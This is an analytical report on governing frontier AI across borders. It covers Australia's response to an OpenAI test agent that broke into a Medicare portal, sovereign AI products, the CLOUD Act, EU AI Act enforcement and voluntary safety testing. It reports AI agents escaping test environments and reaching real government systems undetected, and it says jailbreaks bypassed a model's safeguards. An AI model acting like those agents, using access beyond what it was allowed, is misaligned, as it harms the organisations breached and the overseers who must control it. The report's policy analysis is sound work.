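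The Australian Federal Police could have investigated if somebody had reported a crime, but in early November it said it had received no formal report and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government had by then condemned the intrusion for weeks without formally asking police to investigate. A prosecution would have been difficult anyway, because the main federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. An AI model is not a legal person, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended the breach. Several Australian experts still wanted a prosecution, which would have let a court decide how the law applies to agents. When journalists asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it hadn't technically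 broken the law, he didn't answer directly.

Fining OpenAI would have been no easier, since Australia had no regulator for AI safety and its privacy penalties concern personal information. The government could have stopped using OpenAI's products, but it has instead moved towards engaging with the companies that build frontier models, which Marles said was one of the central recommendations of its review. By November OpenAI was not expected to face any penalty, according to Head Topics.

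### The rules Australia has promised

The government had ordered that review in September. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of its recommendations, and CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that AI companies would have to tell the government immediately when their models "go rogue". But the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), was only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that accepting it created no new duty and set no start date.

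The government has announced firmer plans for a new regulator. The regulator could penalise companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would test the models. Officials will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm, if harm then occurs. This would avoid the problem of proving intent, because prosecutors would have to prove carelessness instead. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, which is sensible when the government may have no other way of learning about an incident. But if the protection is too generous, a company could release agents carelessly and escape punishment by reporting incidents quickly.

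None of this was law by the start of December. In September Andrew Charlton, a junior minister, said the government wanted to introduce bills before the end of the year, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). By November the government planned to publish more details in 2026 and introduce the legislation in 2027.

The government has not published the review's findings, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Marles said the report shows that Australia has "really good cybersecurity protections". Outsiders can't check his claim, and Services Australia, which missed the intrusion, helped carry out the review.

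### What OpenAI says it has changed

OpenAI now promises to notify organisations even when it doesn't fully understand what happened. Kwon told the committee that the company monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. He said this had allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours. That is the best evidence of improvement so far, because the state government could have contradicted him. OpenAI has also further restricted what its models can access during training.

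OpenAI is reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025 and has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents it found. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 specialised chips and costs more than US$500,000 a day. At that cost, a government probably could not repeat the review, even if OpenAI handed over the data. But an outside auditor could check a random sample of the training runs to see whether OpenAI had missed anything.

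Anthropic gave evidence at the same hearing. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar cases involving Australian government sites. Australia has to take that result on trust too. Both companies told parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting, which would at least stop a company from gaining an advantage by not disclosing incidents.

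### What the American authorities could do

OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites during the summer. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI disclosed this in late September. The American public therefore learned of it at about the same time as Australians learned of the Medicare incident, even though OpenAI is based in the US. US officials may have been told earlier in private.

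The United States has much stronger powers to find out what happened. A congressional committee can subpoena Altman, who lives there, and he could be prosecuted for contempt if he refused to appear. It can also demand the company's internal messages. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can compel a company to produce documents and testimony before it brings a case. If OpenAI had misled customers about how well it contained its agents, for example, the commission could treat that as deception.

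Punishment would be less certain even there. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It typically obtains an order that binds the company for years, and can seek fines if the company breaks it. A 2006 law also lets the commission gather evidence for foreign agencies in consumer protection cases. An intrusion into a statistics server that harmed no consumers would not fit that law well, and the commission can choose whether to help.

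### When the intruder is also a supplier

OpenAI had plenty of contacts in the Australian government. It opened a Sydney office in December 2025. Messages released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) show that someone working for the company emailed the final press release to named officials the evening before a launch event that month. Kwon led OpenAI's negotiations with governments, and the Department of Finance briefed Gallagher for a meeting with him that OpenAI had requested. In 2026 OpenAI also ran a workshop in which public servants built tools for their own work, IT Brief Australia reports. Despite these contacts, the security team wrote to a public inbox. A supplier's sales and policy contacts may not help in an emergency unless someone has agreed in advance who calls whom.

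Checking the products that civil servants use would not have prevented the breach, because the model that caused it was not on sale. A government that had never bought anything from OpenAI could have suffered the same intrusion. But Australia, as a customer, has some bargaining power that such a government lacks. It could require any AI supplier to report intrusions by all of its models, including those still in training, and to hand over the records of the agent involved within a few days.

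OpenAI's offer to make amends would deepen Australia's ties to the company. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports that OpenAI will give government and industry bodies technical help and credits from a fund for cyber defenders. OpenAI's models can be very useful for finding security flaws. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* reports that someone used one to find serious flaws in a widely used programming language, which governments and companies rushed to repair in October. But an agency that uses the credits to search its systems for weaknesses would reveal those weaknesses to the company whose agent broke in.

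OpenAI is also setting up an Australian task force, with independent experts, to recommend how AI companies should notify governments and work with them after an incident. OpenAI has relevant experience and information that officials need, but it has an interest in long deadlines and light penalties.

There is no evidence that Australia was lenient with OpenAI because it wanted the company's technology or investment. The damage was small and the criminal law didn't fit the case well, which may be enough to explain the lack of a penalty. But the government is trying to persuade AI companies to train models in Australia, partly because it believes this would give it more "access and influence" with them. More of the companies' staff and records would then be subject to an Australian summons, but ministers would also have more investment to lose if they punished a company.

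## What "sovereign AI" products protect a government against

While Australia hopes for influence over AI companies, other governments want firmer control, which companies now sell to them as "sovereign AI". The phrase can mean anything from a promise to keep files in a certain country to a model that a country trains itself. Some of these products would not have protected a government from the June cut-off of Anthropic's models.

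### What companies are selling

*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), written for Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), surveys the main sovereignty programmes of five American companies: the chip designer Nvidia, the cloud companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS), and OpenAI. It also covers, less systematically, smaller companies around the world that call their products sovereign.

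The team worked from public announcements and counted only projects that fitted its definitions. For example, it counted an Nvidia installation only if Nvidia or an official partner called it an "AI factory", meaning a ready-made package of chips, networking and software. By June 2026 the team had found 18 OpenAI for Countries initiatives, six of them purely educational, and AI factories in 25 countries. It sorted cloud products by who runs the computers. In some, the American company runs everything and adds technical controls on where data goes. In others, a local company runs the American technology. The strictest products have no connection to the American company's worldwide network and mostly serve defence and intelligence agencies.

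This method shows what companies promise, but the team did not test whether the products work. HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of the four authors is a consultant to Google. Even so, Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that these companies' products often change how a country depends on them without ending that dependence, and sometimes deepen it.

The smaller companies depend on foreign suppliers too. Sovereign Australia AI, a start-up that plans to train a model on Australian data, relies on Nvidia's chips. Companies that offer models in local languages mostly adapt weights that American developers have published.

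A foreign component poses less risk once a country has it. Chips and downloaded models keep working if the supplier's government bans further sales, but new purchases can be blocked or delayed. Kazakhstan waited a long time for its first supercomputer because of American export controls on Nvidia's chips.

### From local storage to a home-trained model

Local storage, usually called data residency, is the weakest form of control. The supplier promises to keep a customer's files on computers in a particular country, but it may still process them elsewhere or let staff abroad open them. Singh and Sengupta therefore distinguish data localisation, which concerns where data is stored, from data sovereignty, which also requires legal control and control of the technology that handles the data. Local storage doesn't make the AI less capable, because the model is the same. Sovereign cloud services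 cost more to run than ordinary ones, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, who don't say how much more.

With local processing, the model also runs on chips in the country, as OpenAI's models do for Abu Dhabi's government. This requires a suitable data centre, which OpenAI's partners usually help to finance. Some countries offer something other than money, as Iceland did when it traded Icelandic-language data for access. The company can also shelve a planned data centre, as OpenAI did with its Stargate UK project.

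A ministry can gain more control by holding its own encryption keys, which are needed to read its encrypted files. Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud lets customers keep their keys outside Microsoft's cloud and withdraw access at any time, which leaves Microsoft with files it can't read. But a language model can't summarise an encrypted letter, so the ministry has to let the system decrypt it first, and the readable text stays in the computer's memory while the model works on it. Confidential computing reduces this risk with chips that seal off part of the memory, even from the company running the machine, though the ministry then has to trust the chip's maker. Managing keys also takes skilled staff, and if the ministry loses its keys, it can no longer read its own files.

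Alternatively, the supplier can install its model on the government's own hardware, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov. Google and Microsoft sell disconnected clouds for sensitive work, though Meinhardt and colleagues question whether these clouds are fully disconnected. The government pays for chips and security-cleared staff, and waits longer for updates.

Running its own model is especially expensive for a small country because much of the cost is fixed. As an illustration with invented prices, suppose the servers and staff cost $4 million a year, while a hosted service charges 2 cents per request. A government with 50,000 officials who each make 20 requests on 220 working days would pay $4.4 million a year for the hosted service, so running its own model would save money. With 5,000 officials, the hosted service would cost only $440,000, about a ninth of the cost of running its own model.

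Anyone can download open weights, so a government can use them without the developer's cooperation. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government holding the weights can't lose the model through a change in a company's policy. He is right about the version it holds. He also claims that open models have matched commercial ones for most tasks, but a government may need the strongest model for the remaining tasks, such as finding software flaws, for which governments wanted Mythos. He notes that most of the leading open reasoning models came from China, and some governments would not accept Chinese models.

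The most ambitious option is to train a model domestically. Grogan cites estimates of about $500 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and less than $6 million for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. These figures are second-hand, and the lower one probably excludes staff and earlier experiments. India has set aside about $1.14 billion for a national programme of computing power and AI tools. Although large for public computing, that sum would be small for a country trying to keep up with the most advanced models year after year.

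Money spent on only one part of the problem may do little good. In Singh and Sengupta's planning model, a country's control over its models, M, depends on its spending on models, x, and on its capacity in data, D, and computing, C:

M = 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC

M can't rise above 1, a measures how well the country turns money into capacity, and θ measures how strongly data and computing reinforce each other. A country with D = 0.8 and C = 0.1 gets a product of only 0.08. If both were 0.45, the product would be about 0.20, even though the sum is the same. The multiplication is assumed rather than measured, but it is plausible, because a country with excellent records in its own language still can't train a large model on them without chips.

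### Why storage abroad doesn't defeat the CLOUD Act

Buyers of local storage often want to keep their data away from the US government. The CLOUD Act makes this difficult. Congress passed it in March 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to hand over emails it kept in Ireland. With a warrant or another legal order, American authorities can now demand data that a company under American jurisdiction controls, wherever it is stored. A file in Paris is covered if staff in Seattle can retrieve it or order a subsidiary to do so. A court can also forbid the company to tell its customer about the demand.

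Microsoft confirmed this in June 2025, when a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned two of its managers. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, a senator asked Anton Carniaux, legal director of Microsoft France, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement, and he said he could not. heise online's *Not sovereign* reports that the question concerned data Microsoft receives through the agency that buys for schools and town halls. ActuIA, a French AI news site, quotes the company's representatives as saying, "If we are compelled, we provide the data." They were describing what the law could require, so their answer isn't evidence that the United States has taken French public data in this way.

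The inquiry also blamed the French government for not doing enough to protect public data from the technology giants, according to a summary from the Sénat. French public bodies don't always deal with Microsoft directly. Microsoft told an inquiry at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that resellers and other partners bid for public contracts in its place. A town hall may therefore have a contract with a reseller that has no say in how Microsoft responds to an American court.

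The American cloud companies Microsoft and AWS promise to go to court against any order to suspend their services in Europe, and to pay compensation if they disclose data in breach of EU privacy law. As Meinhardt and colleagues point out, the companies would not need to promise this if their products put them beyond the reach of American law. A company might also have to obey a suspension order while its court case continues.

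Having a local company run the cloud gives a government stronger protection, though more for its data than for the service itself. In France, S3NS, which the defence company Thales controls, uses Google's technology, and Bleu, a joint venture between French companies, uses Microsoft's. If an American court ordered Google to hand over a ministry's files stored with S3NS, Google should have no access to them. But S3NS still needs Google's updates. If the US government banned those, the service could keep running for a time while unrepaired security flaws accumulated.

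Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud uses staff who live in the EU and is separate from Amazon's other systems. But Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, so an American court could order the parent company to make the subsidiaries cooperate. Customers therefore have less legal protection than they would with a French-controlled cloud.

### What each option protects against

The table shows whether each option would protect a government if the failure happened.

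| Option | Home state cuts off supply | Provider cuts off supply | Foreign legal demand for data | Unannounced change to the model | Built-in slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local storage | No | No | No | No | No |
| Local processing | No | No | No | No | No |
| Customer-held keys | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Provider's model on government hardware | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open weights on government hardware | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
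| Model trained at home | Mostly | If the government holds the weights | If no foreign company controls the data | If the government controls updates | Foreign slant only |

Local storage and processing score badly because the provider still operates the service. It can replace a model running in an Abu Dhabi data centre as easily as one running in Texas. These options have other uses, such as complying with local privacy law and giving the country's own courts a better chance of reaching the data. Local chips also remain in the country after a cut-off and could run another model if their operator agreed.

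Encryption keys held by the customer protect stored files from a foreign demand for data. They protect text that the model is processing only if confidential computing works as promised. They don't protect against a cut-off in service, which would leave the government able to read its files but without a model to process them.

If a provider's model runs on government hardware, the installed version can keep working after the provider's service is cut off, but the government gets no more updates and may lose its licence. If the provider receives a demand for the government's data, it has nothing to hand over as long as it has no copy and no remote access. Running the model locally does not remove any slant in its answers, because the slant is built into the model's weights.

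Open weights protect a government better against a cut-off because it can keep using the model without the developer. A foreign state can still block the supply of chips the government needs for expansion, and the developer may stop publishing new versions. The government can reduce the model's slant by training it further on examples of its own, but it can correct only the slant it has noticed.

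Several of the protections a home-trained model offers depend on who runs it. A ministry that rents the model from a national company can still lose access or face an unannounced change to it, and if that company uses an American cloud provider, the CLOUD Act applies again. Training a model at home also replaces a foreign slant with a domestic one, which may suit the government better than it suits a linguistic minority or the opposition.

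### The EU's sovereignty package

The European Commission proposed new rules on cloud and AI services on 3 June, nine days before Lutnick's order to Anthropic. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness*, reports that American companies hold more than 70 per cent of the EU's cloud market. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels, which ITPro's *The EU is charting a course to digital independence* sets out:

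1. The provider stores and processes data in the EU.
2. The provider shows that it is independent of non-EU countries and discloses its software suppliers.
3. EU owners control the provider, and it meets further conditions, such as rules on its staff's citizenship. The Commission can approve some foreign providers.
4. The provider has full control over its software suppliers, and no foreign state can interfere.

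Every public body would have to use at least level 1. Functions such as defence, policing and border control would need a higher level, but the Commission estimates that only 1 per cent of public services are that sensitive. For the rest, the law would require only local storage and processing, which protect against none of the failures in the table. That may be enough for a library catalogue, but a benefits office that can't pay people when its AI system stops needs more protection.

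The Act would also help to triple Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years, according to Evertiq's *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 and Cloud and AI Act* (2026). The European Parliament's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on 18 November, still lists the Act as legislation in progress and notes that critics, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory.

The June cut-off had a clearer influence on the Commission's 7 July plan for cybersecurity and AI. According to Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, the plan promises a "European Blueprint" for access to advanced AI, with emergency measures in case a company or foreign authority withdraws a model. The plan also says that Europe needs its own frontier AI, that this would cost hundreds of billions of euros, and that public money can cover only part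 of it. Sevenard and Cook doubt that Europe has the cheap electricity, fast building permits and political unity this would require.

### France and Germany look beyond Palantir

European security agencies have started to replace another American supplier, Palantir, whose software links and searches large datasets. On 16 June, four days after the cut-off, the French prime minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, would switch to the French company ChapsVision. NDTV's *France Drops US Spy Software Palantir, Bets On Homegrown AI* (2026) reports that he wanted to avoid depending on partners "capable of turning off the tap on access" to AI.

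ChapsVision had won its first DGSI contract in 2024, so France's move may not be a reaction to the Anthropic order, though the timing suggests one. The DGSI renewed its Palantir contract in December 2025 for three years and will keep using the software until ChapsVision's is ready. Mediafax's *Lovitura Europei pentru SUA* reports that this will probably take several years. The DGSI began using Palantir as a stopgap in 2016 and could still be using it more than a decade later.

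Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, reportedly chose ChapsVision even earlier. Intelligence Online's *ChapsVision signe à Berlin* (2026) reported the contract on 15 May. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Verfassungsschutz setzt auf Palantir-Alternative* reports that the BfV had finished testing the software but would not confirm the purchase. According to taz's *Palantir stirbt langsam*, the German armed forces had already rejected Palantir because a Palantir employee would have had to operate the program.

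Several German state police forces still use Palantir. The interior minister of Hesse, one of those states, said in September that he was willing to stop using it, but that the competing product had to improve first (Rath 2026, *Der „Einstieg in den Ausstieg“ von Palantir*). Marc Henrichmann, who chairs the parliamentary committee overseeing Germany's intelligence services, welcomed the BfV's choice but said that performance must count for more than origin (Antena 3, *Agenția germană de spionaj a refuzat gigantul american Palantir*).

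Buying from a European supplier doesn't solve the problem of oversight at home. The BfV needed a change in the law before it could use ChapsVision's software widely, and the German parliament had passed a reform of the intelligence services by mid-November. Buchheim and Harnisch (2026), in *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?*, criticise the reform's rules on AI for using urgency to escape established legal safeguards. They also think the BfV needs stricter control than the foreign intelligence service, and that the law gets this wrong. Critics of Palantir complain that its software can pull in the data of people who merely gave a witness statement or drove past a speed camera, and French software could do the same.

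### Independence or several suppliers

Full independence would require chips, data centres, engineers and a competitive model, and almost no country has all of them. Meinhardt and colleagues call self-sufficiency practically impossible and recommend that governments keep several options available, especially open models. Singh and Sengupta add that strict measures, such as a ban on foreign cloud companies, can especially harm small economies.

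A second supplier helps less if the same state can stop both. Suppose each company has a 5 per cent chance of cutting a government off in a given year, each home state has a 2 per cent chance of ordering its companies to do so, and all these risks are independent.

- With one American supplier, the government has a 6.9 per cent chance of losing its service.
- With two American suppliers, it has a 2.2 per cent chance of losing both. Almost all of the remaining risk is an order from Washington.
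- With one American and one French supplier, the chance of losing both falls to about 0.5 per cent.

The figures are invented, and the last one is optimistic, because a French company may run its model on an American cloud. The government also has to keep the second service ready. If nobody has tested it on real work, it may fail when officials need it.

Most governments would probably do best to use the strongest hosted models for ordinary work, keep a second supplier under another state's law, and hold an open model on their own machines for services that must not stop. A weaker open model could be good enough. For example, a benefits office that normally uses a frontier model could operate for a month with one that handles only simple letters. Sevenard and Cook object that a fallback is not the same as a supply nobody can switch off, and their objection is reasonable for military or cybersecurity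 work. The EU might be able to afford its own frontier model for such work, but Rwanda could not.

Governments also take a risk when they back national champions, companies they favour as their own suppliers. India's government chose Sarvam AI to build a national model, and Nigeria's worked with Awarri. A ministry that has funded and promoted such a company, and moved its services onto the company's software, will be slow to punish it. South Korea supported five teams, so it at least has alternatives. A foreign company can also buy a domestic supplier. The Netherlands had to block an American bid for Solvinity, which runs the login system for Dutch public services.

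Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026), in *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates*, argue that the sovereignty problem arises regardless of where the supplier comes from. A police force reorganises its work around closed software until it can't operate without that software. The software removes bureaucratic delays, some of which protect people by forcing officials to stop and check. A government with its own model also escapes any limits on surveillance that a foreign supplier might set.

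ChapsVision itself may soon supply many governments. Laurence reports in *Pourquoi la DGSI choisit ChapsVision pour remplacer Palantir* that the company is talking to numerous European states and to countries in Asia and the Middle East. The company says it has an independent ethics committee, chaired by a former French ambassador, that can veto contracts and halt projects. Germany's BfV, which avoided an American supplier, could then lose its software if a French company's committee decided to halt the project.

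## How AI companies are overseen across borders today

ChapsVision's own ethics committee can halt its contracts. Outside the United States, the European Union probably has the most legal power over the big American AI companies. Governments elsewhere mostly rely on tests the companies agree to and on their promises to give outsiders access.

### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, including foreign ones. Its strictest duties fall on providers of the most advanced models, which the law calls "systemic risk" models because their failures could cause large-scale damage. These companies must assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties mostly through its AI Office. It has had the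 power to do so only since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

Article 91 of the Act lets the European Commission demand the documents a provider has to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies. If this information is insufficient, or if the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Commission test the model. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for the same access as the company's own employees, including access to the weights, and can make the company switch off logs that would show what the testers are doing. It can also appoint outside experts, and has to consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months. The company may object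 that an expert is not independent, but doesn't choose the replacement.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a company reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a company if it finds that the company intentionally or negligently ignored the request. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

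The procedure is much closer to what Anthropic asked for in June than Lutnick's letter was. Before a fine, the company receives the Commission's preliminary findings, can see the documents behind them and has at least 21 days to answer in writing. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if it sees a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the law.

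A recall would be awkward to use, though, because it would apply only in the EU. European ministries would lose the model while everyone else kept it. The AI Office must consult the AI Board, where member states' governments sit, before testing a model, but Article 93 doesn't require it to do so before a recall. In the spring, the EU's problem was getting access to a model. Its cybersecurity agency was waiting for Mythos, and the Act gives the Commission no power to make a company supply a model.

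### The first requests

Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. The office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. It sent a separate set of questions to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". A company does not have to answer a simple request about certain AI systems, but Article 91 requires a model provider to reply.

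By September the Commission was also responding to the escapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that recalls were possible in extreme cases, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

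Replies to the European Commission's requests arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers.

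European law already requires AI companies to report incidents, which Australian law did not when OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal. The requirement has helped less than one might hope. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said companies had reported incidents but the Commission still had no overall view and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Medicare intrusion, and a reporting deadline would not have made it notice sooner.

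The Commission's legal case may also be weak. Its guidance, *Scope and objectives*, exempts research and development that takes place before a model's release, and the escapes happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers therefore dispute whether the Act covers the escapes at all. According to a Commission official cited in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the rules do not apply during testing but start to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest a different argument, that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

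The second argument seems stronger. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to address risks from developing them, and a company that sells such a model in Europe is clearly a provider. But a defence lawyer could reply that the duty applies to the model on sale, not to a separate experimental model that hasn't been released. If a court agreed, the Act would not cover the kind of model that entered the Medicare portal.

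So far the European Commission has mostly used letters and conversation. Its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes talks with companies as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where talks aren't sufficient. In September the Commission was still building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three European AI policy groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the means to check. Politics may also slow enforcement, because President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

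### What the Act leaves out

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the current text of the Act exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies whether a ministry or a private contractor runs the system. Because of the word "exclusively", the provider of a commercial model that an army buys keeps its general duties, since the model is still on the European market, but the AI Office has no say over what the army does with it. A version built only for armies and intelligence services, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov, would probably fall outside the Act altogether.

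A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars, points out that national security, which the Act excludes, is hard to separate in practice from public security, which it does not exclude. Germany's domestic intelligence service could use ChapsVision's software without being subject to the Act, while the police in Hesse had to comply with it when using a similar product. If the two shared a database, somebody would have to decide which rules governed a search.

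The EU AI Act exempts public authorities outside the EU when they use AI under agreements on police and judicial cooperation, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The exemption applies only if people's rights are adequately protected. Under such an agreement, an American agency could use a model to produce leads on suspects in Lyon and pass them to French investigators without being subject to the Act.

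The EU's AI Act covers ordinary public services, though not yet fully. National authorities supervise most AI systems within their borders, and the European Data Protection Supervisor does the same for the EU's own institutions. But lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or August 2028 for those built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). High-risk systems include those that decide who gets welfare benefits. Until the rules apply, the model behind a benefits office's decisions will be supervised more strictly than the decisions themselves.

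### Institutes that test by agreement

Most government testing of frontier models is voluntary. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American safety institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before and after release. Britain's institute works similarly and tested Mythos Preview on these terms. The company gives the institute's staff access to the model, and they try to get dangerous help from it or break its safeguards. They report their findings to the company, which decides how to respond.

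An early example shows how little the test results bind anyone. In 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Using publicly available jailbreaks, the American team got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. The institutes published this in November, about four weeks after Anthropic released the model. The decision to release it was Anthropic's alone, though it would be unfair to call it reckless on that evidence, since other models of the time had the same weakness.

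Companies may give the institutes access partly because the institutes lack power. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, observes that AI companies are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. Engineers will speak more freely to testers who can't fine their employer. RUSI is more critical of the American scheme for previewing new models, because the threshold that decides which models it covers is classified. The EU's powers, by contrast, are set out in a published law.

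Since November 2024 several institutes have worked together in an international network. Its founding members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

One of its joint exercises tested whether models' safeguards still work in languages other than English. Singapore led it, with Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Another AI model and human reviewers assessed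 the answers.

The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the pattern changed with the type of harm. The automatic grader's reliability also varied. Relying on an automatic grader to test cheaply in a language few engineers speak is therefore risky, because a faulty grader can make a weak safeguard look sound. The participants concluded that translators need to adapt prompts to the local culture and that human graders need clearer instructions.

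This work is useful, and no single institute could easily have done it. It is directly relevant to the worry in Rwanda about tools that fail in Kinyarwanda, though Kinyarwanda was not among the ten languages. But anyone could already download both models, so the exercise needed no company's permission and came too late to stop their release. It did not cover the closed models that governments buy from OpenAI and Anthropic.

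The network can't block a release. As far as is known, none of its institutes can do so alone either. The EU is a partial exception because its representative, the AI Office, is part of the Commission, which can restrict a model. The American institute can't block a release, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which switched off two of Anthropic's models in June by other means. Governments outside the network, such as Chile and Rwanda, can read what it publishes.

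### Promises to let outsiders in

On 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies accept embedded third-party evaluators, meaning outside testers who work inside the company. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Evaluators inside a company can spot problems early because they can watch models that are still in training. With access to OpenAI's training records, they might have noticed the Medicare intrusion in June, and they would have had no commercial reason to delay telling Australia. But they might not have been free to tell it. Under a voluntary scheme, the company chooses its evaluators and agrees with them what they may see and publish, unless it commits to giving up that control. Neither pledge gives a foreign government a right to the findings.

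Outside testers also need oversight. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic's models reached three organisations' real systems because of a faulty set-up at Irregular, which was testing the models for Anthropic. Virkkunen's list of organisations that had lost control of agents included independent evaluators as well as AI companies, according to Punto Informatico. The Commission's check on experts' recent contracts would be worth copying for evaluators, since one that earns most of its income from two companies has a strong incentive not to offend either.

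On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described the accord as a promise to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name somebody to oversee it. He called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

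If the auditors work as financial auditors do, each company will hire and pay its own, and the findings will go to its board. The White House may also see them. Foreign governments did not sign the accord and have no apparent right to the results, although their ministries use the models. They would benefit indirectly if an audit led a company to contain its agents better. But an audit of internal controls checks whether a company follows its own procedures, and a company could follow them fully while supplying a slanted model to twenty governments.

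### Two proposals for a shared forum

The June cut-off prompted a proposal for a US-EU working group on frontier AI, which would aim to settle disputes over export controls before they do damage. The proposal appears in *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, an article from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank on transatlantic relations. The group would build on a commitment in the 2025 US-EU trade deal to work towards recognising each other's cybersecurity rules. It would also draw on the Trusted Tech Alliance, a group of technology companies, and Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI.

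A group like this could have been useful in June, because European officials would have had a named person to call and the State Department would have had a reason to take part. The proposal does not cover what would happen if the United States listened and cut off access anyway. Recognising cybersecurity rules also would not guarantee a supply of models. A forum with two members would not directly help Australia or Kenya, though a promise not to cut off allies suddenly might eventually extend to Australia.

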